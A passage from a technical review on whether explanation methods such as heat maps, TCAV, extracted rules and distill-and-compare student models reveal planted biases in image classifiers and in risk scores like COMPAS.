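The evidence on heat maps of untagged images is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. For three of the four versions, the similarity between maps from biased and normal networks was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. The maps differed, but a user with only one network has nothing to compare them with, and a difference alone would not identify a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown biases.

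Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were told what biases to look for. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Biased network, not told | Biased network, told |
|---|---|---|---|
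| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been told what to look for somewhat more cautious about the biased network, but not enough to reject it. Only the group that had been told and also had TCAV gave the network a median rating below the middle of the scale.

### How far this applies to extracted rules

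Adebayo and colleagues did not test rules, taxonomies or graphs. Rules might be better than heat maps at revealing the tag, because ERIC and NeSyFOLD learn their rules from all the training images, including the tagged ones, while someone using heat maps may never look at a tagged image. A filter that responds to the tag would separate the tagged class from the others almost perfectly, so it would probably appear in one of the first rules.

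The reader would still have to recognise what the filter detects. Someone looking at the ten images that activate it most would probably notice the tag. An automatic naming method that has no label for tags would give the filter another name or none, and blur is not an object. TCAV has a similar limitation because it only measures concepts that someone has thought of.

False alarms are also likely. A filter can respond to the tag even if the later layers don't use it, and a rule learner may select that filter only because it predicts the class.

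### Comparing a student with real outcomes

A readable student is easier to judge when it can be compared with something. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this in *Distill-and-Compare* for risk scores, which courts, police and lenders use to predict people's behaviour. They trained two readable models on the same data, a student to predict the score and a second model to predict the actual outcome, such as whether someone reoffended.

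Both models add up a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features, so one can subtract one model's contributions from the other's. If being under 25 adds 0.6 to the student's prediction and 0.2 to the outcome model's, the score appears to overstate young people's risk relative to the outcomes.

Tan and colleagues first tried the student on scores whose workings they knew. One formula predicted whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The student recovered these numbers exactly and gave zero to all other features. For a Chicago police score, the student gave importance to the eight features that the police said they used and none to eight others, including race and sex.

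COMPAS, the score at the centre of Rudin's argument, was harder to copy. The student's predictions were typically off by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. A statistical test suggested that the data lacked features that COMPAS used. The student gave African Americans a higher risk and white people a lower one than the outcome model did, but race could be standing in for the missing features, so Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model applies here too. The recorded outcomes may also reflect discrimination, which would make them a poor standard for fairness.

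Tan and colleagues recommend giving the student model features such as race even if the original model does not use them. Without these features, a racial bias can spread across income, education and other related features, where it is harder to see. A rule set can agree closely with a biased model and still show no bias.

A similar comparison should be possible for images, using one set of rules that predicts the network's answers and another that predicts the correct labels, both written in terms of the same named objects. A condition that appeared only in the first set would be worth checking. But if every X-ray of one class had a tag, the tag would appear in both sets, so the second set would have to be learned from images without the planted fault.

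### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted a bias in an image classifier and then scored extracted rules, a taxonomy or a graph on revealing it. Some older experiments are similar. For example, Ge and colleagues photographed toy vehicles in fixed poses. Soilis (2020), in a Delft thesis, trained networks on biased images and checked whether the extracted features, described in words, matched the bias.

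The closest recent test uses descriptions in ordinary language. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance on visual attributes. An AI agent proposes a feature that a model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and revises the idea if the model's scores don't fit. The agent's answers improved with these revisions. It also found that YOLOv8, a later relative of YOLOv5, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

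However, these 130 models would not be a fair test for ERIC or NeSyFOLD. Each combines an object detector with a separate detector for the planted feature, and lowers the score when that feature is missing. The model's reliance on the feature therefore comes from how these parts are connected, not from filters that learned it from biased images.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) ranks the internal concepts of trained networks by how they would have to change to correct the network's mistakes. The top concepts matched the known false cue in Waterbirds and in a set of coloured digits, but only partly matched gender in CelebA. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds, which is good evidence that the network had used them. The method produces a ranked list of concepts, but no rules that relate them to each other.

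The CLEVR-Hans images, introduced in *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), are suitable for testing rules. They are drawn scenes with planted false cues. In one class, every large cube is grey in the training images but can be any colour in the test images. An ordinary convolutional network relied on the grey colour, and heat maps did not make clear what rule it had learned. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) and *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) both use CLEVR-Hans, but they test systems that classify by reasoning or learned rules, not rules extracted from a trained network.

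The correct rule for that class requires a large cube and a large cylinder of any colour. An extraction method that returned this rule for the network that relied on grey would fail the test, because a faithful rule would have to mention grey.
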